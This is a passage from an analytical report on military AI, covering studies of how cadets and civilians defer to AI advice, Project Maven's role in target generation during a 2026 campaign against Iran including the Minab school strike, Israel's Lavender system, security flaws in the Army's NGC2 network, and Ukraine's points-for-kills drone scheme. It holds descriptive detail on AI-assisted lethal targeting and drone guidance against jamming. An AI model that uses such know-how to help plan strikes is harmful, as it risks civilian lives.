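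People changed their answer after 23 percent of the recommendations. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate background, and 16 percent among those with the most, so a moderate background seems to make people most willing to defer.

Telling participants that the AI had undergone extensive testing raised the switching rate by only 1.7 percentage points. If soldiers reacted the same way, assurance would hardly affect how they used a system. But the participants were members of the public, and they averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing. They therefore had good reason to take advice from almost any source, tested or not.

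Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people of similar age from the earlier sample who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone could check the answer against a guide, the cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of all rounds, including those where the advice was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0 percent. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores, the estimates are 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the civilians.

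The cadets also paid attention to testing. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser had been extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference. The matched civilians switched at about the same rate in both testing conditions, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. This is the most direct sign in these studies that future officers value assurance, since they acted on it as well as praising it.

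The label, though, was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, which the experimenters had set at random. The cadets had no way of knowing this and behaved sensibly, but the result also means that an unfounded claim of testing could win their trust. Paying attention to such claims protects soldiers only if the claims are honest.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of cases, almost the same as the civilians' 45.1 percent, and conclude that aversion was much more common than bias. The count of rejections looks too high. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. About half the advice was right, so the 229 recorded rejections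 would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. In most of those rounds, the cadet had probably identified the aircraft correctly and kept that answer.

The comparison between cadets and civilians has weaknesses too. The civilians came from nine countries and took part in 2022, before ChatGPT had made AI familiar. The cadets scored 77 percent during practice and the civilians 52 percent. The adjusted estimates account for this, but the cadets may have differed in other ways that mattered. Only 45 percent of the invited cadets completed the survey, for a tiny amount of course credit. Kahn and colleagues think military education explains the result but say they cannot prove it.

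The aircraft identification experiment also tested only one kind of overreliance, following bad advice. It could not show whether people overlook things that the machine fails to flag. For the brigade's analysts, this second error is the more likely danger. If the software fails to mark a truck in the snow, they have no wrong mark to reject, and they have to notice the truck themselves in hours of video that they bought the software to avoid watching.

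Better reliability can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more errors of this general kind with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Hawley worried about the same effect in crews watching a Patriot system that nearly always worked. A brigade that asks for dependable software and control over it may get the software but gradually lose the control, even if it gave both due weight.

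In another experiment, *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had participants in simulated combat decide whether to shoot, either with or without software that interpreted what they saw. The Australian Army Research Centre, which published the work, reports that the software made no significant difference in simple situations, where people were confident in what they saw. Deference to the software is more likely to matter when people cannot see for themselves, which is the situation armies buy it for.

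Misplaced trust can come from standard procedures as well as from an operator's own bias. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior leaders are responsible for the error. They suggest testing this with whole teams, because a survey of individuals leaves out the commander who wants an answer in ten seconds.

### Caution without a cost

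In all these studies, respondents could choose caution without facing its consequences. An officer who marked down an autonomous system did not have to send soldiers into a town without it, and a cadet who kept his first answer did not delay a strike on a launcher about to fire. People answering at a staff college are also rested, safe and aware of the approved answer. Lushenko argues that varying many features at once makes that answer harder to give, but it is still obvious that civilian deaths should lower the rating.

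Commanders have sometimes accepted less safety or reliability to get other capabilities they wanted. Senior British officers defended the Snatch Land Rover for its mobility after its casualties were well known, and American commanders asked for more Predators although the drone crashed often. These decisions show that high ratings for safety or reliability on a questionnaire are a poor guide to what users will give up for them. The choices of units that pick their own drones, as some do in Ukraine, are better evidence.

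The surveys are still evidence against the simplest form of the sceptics' claim, that users care little about reliability and control. Controllers, war-college officers, Finnish staff officers and West Point cadets all responded to one or the other, usually without much prompting. The evidence for the sceptics is narrower. University cadets accepted inaccurate systems that helped the mission, and officers approved of tactical AI that they did not trust. It remains untested whether users give enough weight to reliability when a more reliable system takes longer to arrive. A choice experiment could test this cheaply by adding a delivery date and a failure rate to the list of features.

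## AI for targeting and command: what users' demand has rewarded

Project Maven is the real counterpart of the imaginary brigade's vehicle-finding software. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to have computers search drone video, and American headquarters now use its software to choose targets and match weapons to them. Operators have praised it, complained about it and sometimes switched parts of it off, so its history is better evidence of how buyers respond to users' behavior than a questionnaire would be.

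### From drone video to a targeting system

Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded more video than analysts could watch, and some of it went unreviewed, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work set up a small team under Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, to apply AI to the problem. Cukor later said staff had been spending 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Google supplied early technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir became the main partner.

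Palantir's Maven Smart System puts satellite images, drone video, radar and written reports on one map. Image-recognition models draw boxes around possible targets. A user can select a box, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order an attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and AI Office, said this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next.

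The Pentagon, rather than the units that would use the system, made the first push. Cukor wanted to connect intelligence analysts to the units that fire, and found willing partners in the 18th Airborne Corps, which deploys to crises at short notice. Its commander, General Michael Kurilla, and an artillery officer, Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the effort using interviews with members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors, and Probasco's observation of one exercise. Soldiers were sceptical at first, and one said the technology didn't work.

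The corps set goals instead of fixed requirements and worked in 90-day cycles. Developers changed the software, soldiers used it in an exercise, and the soldiers' complaints guided the next cycle. Company engineers sat beside the soldiers, teaching them and noting what annoyed them. Sometimes the programme gave two companies the same task and compared the results. When soldiers noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved it across a range of conditions. Operators also turned algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall.

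This is the best evidence so far for trusting users. The soldiers spotted the same weather fault that worries the brigade in its snowy valley, reported it and got it fixed. They could do so because the fault appeared often during exercises, where engineers contracted to repair it could see it. Another contractor tested the system continuously, so the corps did not rely on soldiers' impressions alone. However, Probasco mostly interviewed people with a stake in the project, and left out details of the system's performance because it was still in operational use.

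Kurilla judged progress by the efficiency of targeting. With about 20 people, the corps matched the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American history. Army leaders then hoped that units could make 1,000 good decisions an hour on whether to accept or dismiss a target. If a cell of 20 made all of those decisions, each would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Some of the 2,000 staff in 2003 presumably spent their time checking one another's work, and removing those checks would count as an improvement in efficiency.

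Kurilla later led Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and by 2024 its version of Maven drew on 179 data sources. The software reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir says that number has doubled every six months, and CSIS infers from this that there were about 80,000 users a year later. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, told DefenseScoop that use had spread as far down as platoons in some cases. He credited exposure to the technology, including outreach to individual commands, so some of the growth came from the military promoting its own software.

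Users' demand did bring money for upkeep. Maven had been funded largely through research contracts, and some companies worked on it at a loss. In March 2026 Deputy Secretary Feinberg ordered that it become a programme of record, and the 2027 budget request includes $2.3 billion for Maven and a companion battle-management system. Thousands of mine-resistant trucks had reached the field before anyone budgeted for their long-term maintenance. Maven got a permanent place in the budget only after nine years, but demand for it was still rising at the time.

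### The campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Central Command used Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude inside it, to generate and rank targets. Officials were generous with some figures:

| What officials or reporters measured | Figure |
|---|---|
| Targets struck in the first 24 hours | More than 1,000 |
| Targets struck in 38 days | About 13,000 |
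| Time to draw up lists of proposed targets | Minutes, where earlier wars took hours |
| Use of Maven on unclassified networks, month on month | Up 38% |
| Use of Maven on classified networks, month on month | Up 89% |
| Peak daily tokens (the pieces of text a language model reads or writes) | Up 4,425%, about 45 times the earlier peak |

The first day averaged one target every 86 seconds, and the whole campaign averaged about 340 targets a day. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) puts the opening tempo at more than double that of the 2003 invasion. CSIS says 1,000 targets in a day is ten times what was possible before Maven. Nobody outside the Pentagon can check how much of the increase is due to the software, because the pace of an air campaign also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range and how many targets planners prepared before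 the war.

The usage figures come from Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, whose title quotes Stanley on the troops' enthusiasm. It is hard to tell from them whether users liked the tool, because staff work harder in a war and would have used it more either way. Token counts are even less informative, because a program that drafts summaries or runs AI agents can use millions of tokens without anyone reading the result. Before the war, Abou-Elias and Hartung complained in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the Pentagon measured success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability, and the figures released afterwards fit that complaint.

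Officials did not disclose what share of Maven's detections were correct, broken down by weather, terrain or type of target. They also did not disclose how often staff rejected a recommendation or how many strikes hit the wrong thing. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor (2026) on Maven's performance. Stanley said his office was testing its algorithms diligently and that people and machines could catch each other's mistakes, but he gave no results.

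Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since then, so these figures are probably too low for 2026. They also can't be used to calculate the share of strikes that went wrong, because they cover single objects in images, while people reviewed the detections and other intelligence went into each decision.

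The comparison still helps to explain why a less accurate tool could be popular. Suppose that in an hour analysts review 100 objects and identify 84 correctly, while the software reviews 1,000 and identifies 600 correctly. For someone looking for a column of vehicles, the software is far better because it finds about seven times as many. But it also makes 400 mistakes, compared with the analysts' 16. Someone has to remove those mistakes before anyone fires, and a commander who counts targets will notice the correct identifications long before the errors.

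*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, as saying that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the Strait of Hormuz was effectively closed. Choosing the wrong measure of success is a strategic failure that perfectly reliable software would not have prevented. But engineers also improve what their users measure, and a count of targets gives them no reason to work on the 400.

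### What mistaken strikes show about the software

On the first day, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and other counts are higher. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so the evidence about Maven's part comes from leaks. The Washington Post (2026) cites a preliminary finding that the United States was at fault and that the cause may have been outdated targeting data. An official told CNN (carried by KEYT) that the failures went back years.

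The leaked accounts disagree about who or what was to blame. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which people involved in the review said that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, Maven included it among its recommended targets, and some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people who worked from old information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but reviewers who did not compare them with earlier images had little reason to doubt the record. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, adds that the military missed a note saying the site was a school.

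On both accounts the record was wrong, and no one has reported that an image-recognition model mistook the school for a barracks. The software put the old record into a target list within minutes, in a form that some staff found convincing. Whether that makes Maven unreliable depends on whether the databases count as part of the system. Its code may have worked exactly as Palantir intended, but commanders who use it also rely on the databases, and nobody had kept this entry up to date. Updating records is sustainment work, which gets no credit when success is measured by the number of targets.

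Civilian-harm specialists, who provide a check outside the software, did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts. The Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York, argues that these cuts, along with cuts to weapons testing, make it harder to ensure that AI-assisted systems work without excessive harm to civilians.

At a rate of one school per 1,000 targets, a campaign of 13,000 targets would include about 13 such errors. Targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could help catch these mistakes by comparing each site with public maps and flagging anything suspicious for a person to review. Nothing about Maven prevented such a check, but it would have slowed the processing of some targets, and nobody had required it for the strike.

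In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that two of the men inside died and the third lost an arm. The survivor says they were farm workers on their way home, a claim the American military rejected. If he is right, Maven detected the vehicle correctly, but someone drew the wrong conclusion from the detection.

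Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians. According to his headline, harm rose. The military has not disclosed which strikes used Maven, so the rise could equally come from more strikes or looser rules. Still, the lack of evidence for a reduction counts against the promise of fewer civilian deaths, which Trump gave in June as one reason for adopting AI quickly.

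### Pressure for targets in Gaza

One account of Israel's software includes an error rate, although the Israeli military disputes that account. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, drew on interviews with six intelligence officers to describe two systems. Gospel recommended buildings to attack. Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

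According to these officers, the army approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 percent correct. If that rate held for the whole list of 37,000, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could review the whole list in about 206 hours.

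The officers said that their superiors constantly pressed them for more targets, and that on days with too few names they lowered the score needed for an attack. Lowering it would have raised the error rate above the rate found in the sample, because the software was less sure about the added names. On this account, the army knew roughly how often the system was wrong and chose more targets anyway, the operators worked to a quota that others had set, and neither they nor their commanders suffered the consequences of a wrong name.

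The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently check whether each target meets the requirements of international law. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot test either account. The military published no error rate of its own, and its description of Lavender as a database does not show how long anyone spent on each entry.

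### A command network with open doors

The US Army's Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) comes closer to a clean test of fielding a system early and fixing it afterwards. It is meant to give a division one network for its maps, messages, sensors and weapons. In July 2025 the Army gave a prototype contract to a team led by the defence company Anduril that included Palantir. In the Army's announcement, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, the general in charge of modernisation promised speed and "Soldiers at the center of design".

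On 5 September Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology officer responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo, "We cannot control who sees what." Chiulli added that the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure, and rated the platform "very high risk" because an enemy might gain lasting access without anyone noticing. Pomerleau disclosed the memo around the beginning of October in *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, and Reuters (2025) reported that Palantir's shares closed 7.5 percent lower that Friday.

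The Army said that by then it had dealt with the main risks. According to Particle's *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a digest of news reports, Garciga said most problems took days or weeks to fix and one application still needed work. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot of a normal development process. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform, which is compatible with the memo because some of the worst flaws were in other companies' applications. All these assurances come from the buyer and the sellers, and no independent tester has published a result.

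If they are accurate, the repair came within about a month, well under the roughly two years allowed in the earlier timing example. Several things made that possible. The prototype was with troops in training, so an intruder would have learned about exercises, not a war. Software is quick to change. Most importantly, Chiulli's job was to look for such faults, and the system could not get full authorisation until someone in that job was satisfied.

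Soldiers would probably not have reported these flaws in their feedback. It is convenient when every authorised user can open every file, and users don't see that their activity isn't being logged. Fixing either flaw makes the software slightly harder to use. An office that guided the project by user satisfaction or hours of use could have left both flaws alone, or even counted them as strengths.

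The Army has since tried to make searching for flaws part of development. According to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026), every application first goes through a risk assessment and a technical review, and cybersecurity teams scan new software as engineers add it and for as long as troops use it. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) identifies a mismatch between the 30-day rule for new models and an authorisation process that routinely takes three to six months. The Army's approach is one answer to that mismatch, but it doesn't solve a second problem in the same study, which is that each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough. A model that has satisfied the Air Force's testers therefore has to start from scratch with the Navy's.

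In July 2026 the Army declared its new command network, NGC2, ready to scale. U.S. Army's *Army leaders* quotes an official as saying the biggest risk was "not moving fast enough". But in Army Times' *Army's new battlefield command system ready to scale*, General Patrick Ellis, whose division had tested the network, called it "functional but not optimized" and expected to spend a year refining how his troops fight with it. The program's weak point has shifted from security to sustainment. The Army asked for $3.3 billion for 2026 and hopes to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication. It had neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the total cost. GAO recommended in August that it produce both, and the Army agreed. Until the estimate exists, nobody can tell whether funding for fixes will last as long as the network is in use.

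### Where feedback worked

In these programmes, users' feedback reliably improved speed, ease of use and the number of data sources on one screen. It improved reliability when faults were frequent and obvious, as with the algorithm that performed poorly in changing weather. It did little to improve assurance. After the Iran campaign, officials published token counts when they could have published accuracy under different conditions. Users had no reason to complain about the out-of-date record in Minab or the open files in NGC2, because neither caused them any trouble.

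Soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps disabled algorithms they had stopped trusting, whereas some Central Command staff reportedly accepted recommendations too readily. Both groups used versions of the same product, but the corps was running exercises, with engineers present and targets that could wait, while Central Command was fighting under leaders who wanted more than 1,000 targets struck in a day. Their commanders' demands are a likelier explanation for the difference than the operators' character. However, the reports on Central Command rest on unnamed sources, and Probasco does not count how often soldiers in the corps failed to notice a fault.

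Usage data also doesn't show why users switch an algorithm off. In the corps, the 90-day cycle worked because someone asked, and developers were on hand to hear that the weather was to blame. Under a rule that ties funding to usage, switching it off would count only as a drop in use.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Operators' feedback has had the least influence over who may set limits on the software. In November 2024 Palantir and Anthropic agreed to bring Claude to classified networks, where it became the only advanced language model available. Anthropic's terms, which the Pentagon had accepted, barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked to replace those limits with permission for any lawful use, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, which obliges defense contractors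 to remove Claude from their work for the department. Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Anthropic went to court, and CSIS describes the company's early results there as mixed.

The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reports Hegseth's position that no contractor may dictate how the military uses its weapons. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, also pointed to a practical problem, saying that the department had been "single-threaded" on one AI supplier and could not easily switch on another because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work.

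According to Particle, Anthropic argued that current models are not reliable enough for lethal decisions. That argument supports only one of Anthropic's two limits, the ban on fully autonomous weapons. This ban also directly concerns controllability, because no operator approves each strike by such a weapon. American policy allows these weapons after senior officials have reviewed them, so limiting use to what is "lawful" would let the department decide whether an operator must approve each strike. The other limit, the ban on mass surveillance, protects people's rights, and a more accurate model would make such surveillance more intrusive.

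Suppliers, commanders and Congress each lack something needed to make the decision. A supplier sees how its model fails for all its customers, so it may know about rare faults that no unit has encountered. But it cannot observe classified operations, is not accountable to voters, and may be wrong about what a mission requires. Commanders are accountable for the result and understand the stakes, but the Army ran Patriot in automatic mode for years, relying on assurances that its own researchers doubted. Congress could bind every supplier and commander, and Arms Control Today has reported that a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. However, statutes are slow to write and too general to establish whether a given model can distinguish a school from a barracks.

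Contractual limits on use also restrain the Pentagon only as much as the least restrictive supplier's do. On 1 May the Pentagon raised the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX among those that had reached agreements. A company that refuses a use now mostly just loses the business. The larger roster gives the department more control, since it can drop a poor model without losing the capability. But Kane and Chaudhry point out that it has not added testers, staff or legal capacity to match, so it is no better able to tell which model is dependable for a given task.

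The order to remove Claude came while use of Maven was breaking records. If users' demand had decided the matter, Claude would probably have stayed. Analysts who had learned from experience where Claude tended to go wrong now have to learn this again for its replacement, because Claude's failures are no guide to the new model's.

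## Drones in Ukraine and the United States: what units choose and how it performs

Ukrainian drone crews can switch suppliers when a product disappoints them, unlike headquarters staff who use Maven. Ukraine credits units with points for confirmed hits and lets them spend the points on equipment they choose, so their preferences help decide which factories get orders. The United States has mostly tried to buy drones quickly by having senior officials set the numbers and deadlines.

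### How a hit becomes an order

The scheme, which most people call ePoints, began in 2024 as the Army of Drones Bonus. Brave1, a government agency that supports defence technology, designed it. A crew that hits a target uploads the footage. The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two videos, for example one from the attack drone and one from a surveillance drone. Once officials have verified the hit, the unit receives points to spend in the Brave1 Market, an online shop for drones, ground robots and electronic warfare equipment. Mukhina (2026) reports in Euromaidan Press that the shop offers 1,800 items and that those in stock arrive in about eight days. By comparison, the Pentagon's 2005 timetable for joint urgent needs allowed 41 days before buying started.

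The point values are classified, but officials have disclosed several. Cleave (2026) gave the fullest public list in The Telegraph. The commander of Ukraine's National Guard told the state news agency Ukrinform (2026) in November that his units' 1.7 million points were worth $195 million, or about $115 per point.

| Confirmed result | Points | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Wounding a soldier | 8 | $900 |
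| Killing a soldier | 12 | $1,400 |
| Killing a drone operator | 25 | $2,900 |
| Destroying a tank | 40 | $4,600 |
| Destroying a multiple rocket launcher | 50 | $5,700 |
| Capturing a soldier with a drone | 120 | $13,800 |

The government changes these values as the war changes. In 2025 a unit earned six points for killing a soldier and a heavy "Baba Yaga" drone cost 43, so it needed eight kills to buy one, according to DefenseMirror's *Ukrainian Forces to Get Reward Points for Killing Russian Soldiers, Destroying Equipment*. That September the government doubled the reward for killing a soldier because Russia had begun attacking with small groups of infantry. On 4 December 2026 the government made the reward for shooting down a jet-powered Geran drone five times the reward for a propeller-driven one, according to Laichter (2026), *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units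 for downing jet drones*.

About 95 percent of drone units have joined, according to the Kyiv Independent. Laichter reports that units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the Market's first year and that about 500,000 items reached more than 400 units, which is roughly $2,000 an item. By November Mukhina put total orders above $2 billion. Points cannot account for all of these orders. Brave1's head, Andrii Hrytseniuk, told RBC-Ukraine (2026) that purchases with points had held at about 5 billion hryvnias (some $110 million) a month since the spring. If Laichter's and Mukhina's totals count the same things, most of the second billion came from other funds.

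### What the points reward

The scheme reflects the preferences of both the government, which decides what a hit is worth, and the units, which choose their drones. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses lessons for his regiment, said in Business Insider's *Ukraine ‘E-Points’ System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026) that his unit could buy the "specific drone that we like and need" instead of one the ministry pushed on it. In the same article, Scott Boston, a RAND analyst, said the purchases send a "marketplace signal" about which gear units want and which is unnecessary.

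That signal reflects some kinds of reliability. Suppose a unit pays $500 for a small attack drone and 40 of every 100 hit their targets, so each hit costs $1,250. A guidance module that adds about $70 to the price of each drone pays for itself if it raises the number of hits to 46 per 100. A drone that breaks, loses its way or is jammed earns the unit nothing and has to be replaced. Crews therefore have a reason to care about the cost per hit, which depends on both price and reliability, and they learn it from their own flights within days.

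The published point values are all rewards, with no deduction for hitting a civilian car or friendly troops. The reviewers' check of the footage should stop a unit from earning points for such a strike, but under the published terms the unit loses only the drone, as it would if the strike had missed. The secret list may contain penalties, and Ukrainian soldiers are in any case subject to military law.

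A unit also gains no points for using a drone that its pilot can call off at the last moment, or one that disarms its warhead after a failed attack. Crews have their own reason to avoid faulty warheads, which endanger whoever arms them, but unexploded drones left in a field endanger the people who plough it later.

The prisoner bonus shows that the government can reward restraint. UNN's *Ukraine uses a viral gaming system for drone attacks*, which relays an interview with Mykhailo Fedorov, then a deputy prime minister and now defence minister, reports that capturing a soldier earns ten times the reward for killing one because Ukraine needs prisoners to exchange. Whatever the motive, the bonus gives crews a strong material reason to accept a surrender when they can. A similar bonus for aborting a doubtful strike would be harder to run, because officials would have no hit to verify.

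The ministry publishes rankings of units by points, and this competition adds to the pressure for hits. Beehner and Poltorakov (2026), in *How the Gamification of the Battlefield Is Reshaping War*, warn that methods borrowed from games will challenge norms on the treatment of non-combatants, but they think the outcome depends on how armies use them. Poltorakov is a major in the Ukrainian army. A drone commander quoted in Firstpost's *How Ukraine rewards troops engaged in war* called the system "a brutal game" that turns human lives into points.

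Units can also spend points on drones that have had less official checking. An earlier revision of the scheme, described in dev.ua's *e-points 2.0*, let them order Ukrainian attack drones that the ministry had not "codified" (formally registered for military use). Crews get new designs sooner and take over part of the testing. They may be the best testers available for a cheap, single-use drone, since a few dozen flights will expose a bad batch.

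### A record of successes

Fedorov presents the scheme as a source of knowledge as well as supplies. In ArmyInform's *Record 'ePoints'* (2026), he said that every strike is confirmed on video and that this data makes effective management decisions possible. American auditors found no such pooled record for urgent purchases in Iraq and Afghanistan, so the Ukrainian archive is an advance.

But crews have no reason to upload the flights that failed, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the archive. Sales figures help only a little. Units ordered more than 590,000 drones through the Market in the first nine months of 2026, according to Ukrinform, but they also flew drones that the ministry supplied directly, and some of the Market's drones only carry out surveillance.

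The archive could still reveal rare mistakes that no single unit would notice. Cleave reports more than 100,000 hits in December 2025, or about 250 for each of the 400 units. If one hit in 1,000 were on the wrong target, a unit would make such a mistake about once every four months and might never learn of it. The reviewers in Kyiv would have about 100 cases a month, if crews submitted the footage and reviewers recorded why they rejected each claim. The ministry has not published a count of rejected claims.

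### Why pilots want AI guidance

Most small attack drones are FPVs, or first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers using live video from the drone's camera. Jammers drown out the radio link, and the link usually fails near the target, where the drone is low and the jammer is close. Jamming brings down half or more of these drones before they reach their targets, according to Euromaidan Press's summary of a Forbes article.

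AI guidance for the last stretch of flight, called terminal guidance, is a way round this. The pilot flies towards the target and selects it on the screen. Software on the drone then tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it, even if the radio link drops. The Kyiv Independent describes this "last-mile targeting" as fairly standard on FPVs. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* explains that makers sell it in small modules that fit many types of drone. Each module has a chip with software and sometimes a camera.

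Some pilots say the guidance lets them attempt strikes they otherwise could not. In Reuters' *Ukrainian drone pilots look to AI for battlefield edge* (2025), a pilot with the call sign Mex described hitting what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away. Without the guidance, he said, "we simply could not hit it".

Figures on how often the guidance works are scarce. The Forbes article gives a hit rate of 80 percent, which is a claim made on behalf of the technology, not an independent measurement. If it is right, a $500 drone with the $70 module would cost about $710 per hit, compared with at least $1,000 for drones without the module, half or more of which never arrive.

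Crews who tried early versions were less impressed. The commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit told Forbes that his unit's tests were inconclusive because the software could lock on only when the target stood out clearly from its background. A pilot of the 110th Mechanised Brigade called the technology "raw, unfinished" in an interview with Euromaidan Press (2025). It performed poorly against moving targets, such as a vehicle on rough ground. These conditions are common in combat because soldiers hide vehicles and keep them moving.

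Opinion seems to have improved since then, though the evidence is a handful of interviews. In October 2026, Radio Svoboda (2026) quoted a speaker who called the technology "super" because it spots a target from a kilometre away, before the pilot can see it. A month earlier, the Ukrainian news agency UNN (2026) reported that AI helps drones navigate and recognise targets under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelensky has warned that AI might take the lead in battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

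### Waiting for a dependable cable

Many crews dealt with jamming by using fibre-optic drones instead. These unwind a thin glass thread that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* reports that after trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025, both Russia and Ukraine turned to producing fibre-optic ones in large numbers.

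Unlike AI guidance, a cable also keeps the pilot in control until impact. If the software locks on from a kilometre away and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, it takes 40 seconds to reach the target. If the link is lost, the pilot cannot stop the attack during that time, even if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. Crews buy the guidance for use when the link is lost, so this limitation follows from its purpose and is not a defect. Crews may have bought fibre-optic drones only to avoid jamming, so the purchases are not evidence that they wanted to be able to call off a strike.

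Some Ukrainian units waited for more reliable drones during the war, even though they could buy other models at once. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) quotes a crew commander who said that few fibre-optic drones were truly reliable and that there was "always a queue for them". The models that units could buy without waiting performed erratically, and quality varied sharply from one batch to the next. The American surveys of officers and cadets did not include a question on whether respondents would wait longer for a more reliable system.

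One commander's account is weak evidence, and a queue is also a sign of short supply. Other crews presumably bought the quicker drones, or the makers would have stopped selling them. According to the same article, the quality of a unit's drones often depends on how much money it can raise, so a poor unit's purchases may understate how much it values reliability.

### What the market did not produce

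Hrytseniuk told RBC-Ukraine about a safety feature that did not come from orders alone. Brave1's staff had noticed that many pilots sat right beside their ground stations and antennas, and a pilot absorbed in steering may not see an enemy drone coming. About a year earlier, Brave1 had therefore made remote control a priority, so that pilots could connect to the station from a distant bunker. He said this was now standard for interceptor drones and spreading to bombers.

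The danger to operators in this case was well known, since Laichter reports that Ukraine itself pays double for killing Russian drone operators. Yet an agency had to push the remedy. Pilots may have wanted it all along and found nobody selling it, in which case their purchases would not have shown the demand. Hrytseniuk described his agency's grants more generally as a way to advance technologies that the market had not developed by itself, though he has an interest in crediting the agency. The grants run from 500,000 to 8 million hryvnias (about $11,000 to $180,000), which is negligible compared with spending on purchases.

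The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Updated e-Points system* also announces a multiplier for innovative uses of uncrewed systems, meant to find and spread effective tactics. This puts something like lead-user theory into practice. A safer way of doing an old job earns no multiplier unless it also leads to a verified result.

The ministry hopes that its newest reward, fivefold points for downing jet-powered drones, will encourage units to use fast interceptors and autonomous turrets, according to RBC-Ukraine. Friendly drones also cross the airspace these turrets defend, as friendly aircraft did with Patriot in 2003. A crew misses out on a large reward if its turret fails to fire, but under the published terms it loses no points for shooting down a friendly drone. The crew that lost the drone would certainly complain, so commanders may hear about such errors more quickly than about harm to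 civilians.

### Replicator and the boats that stopped

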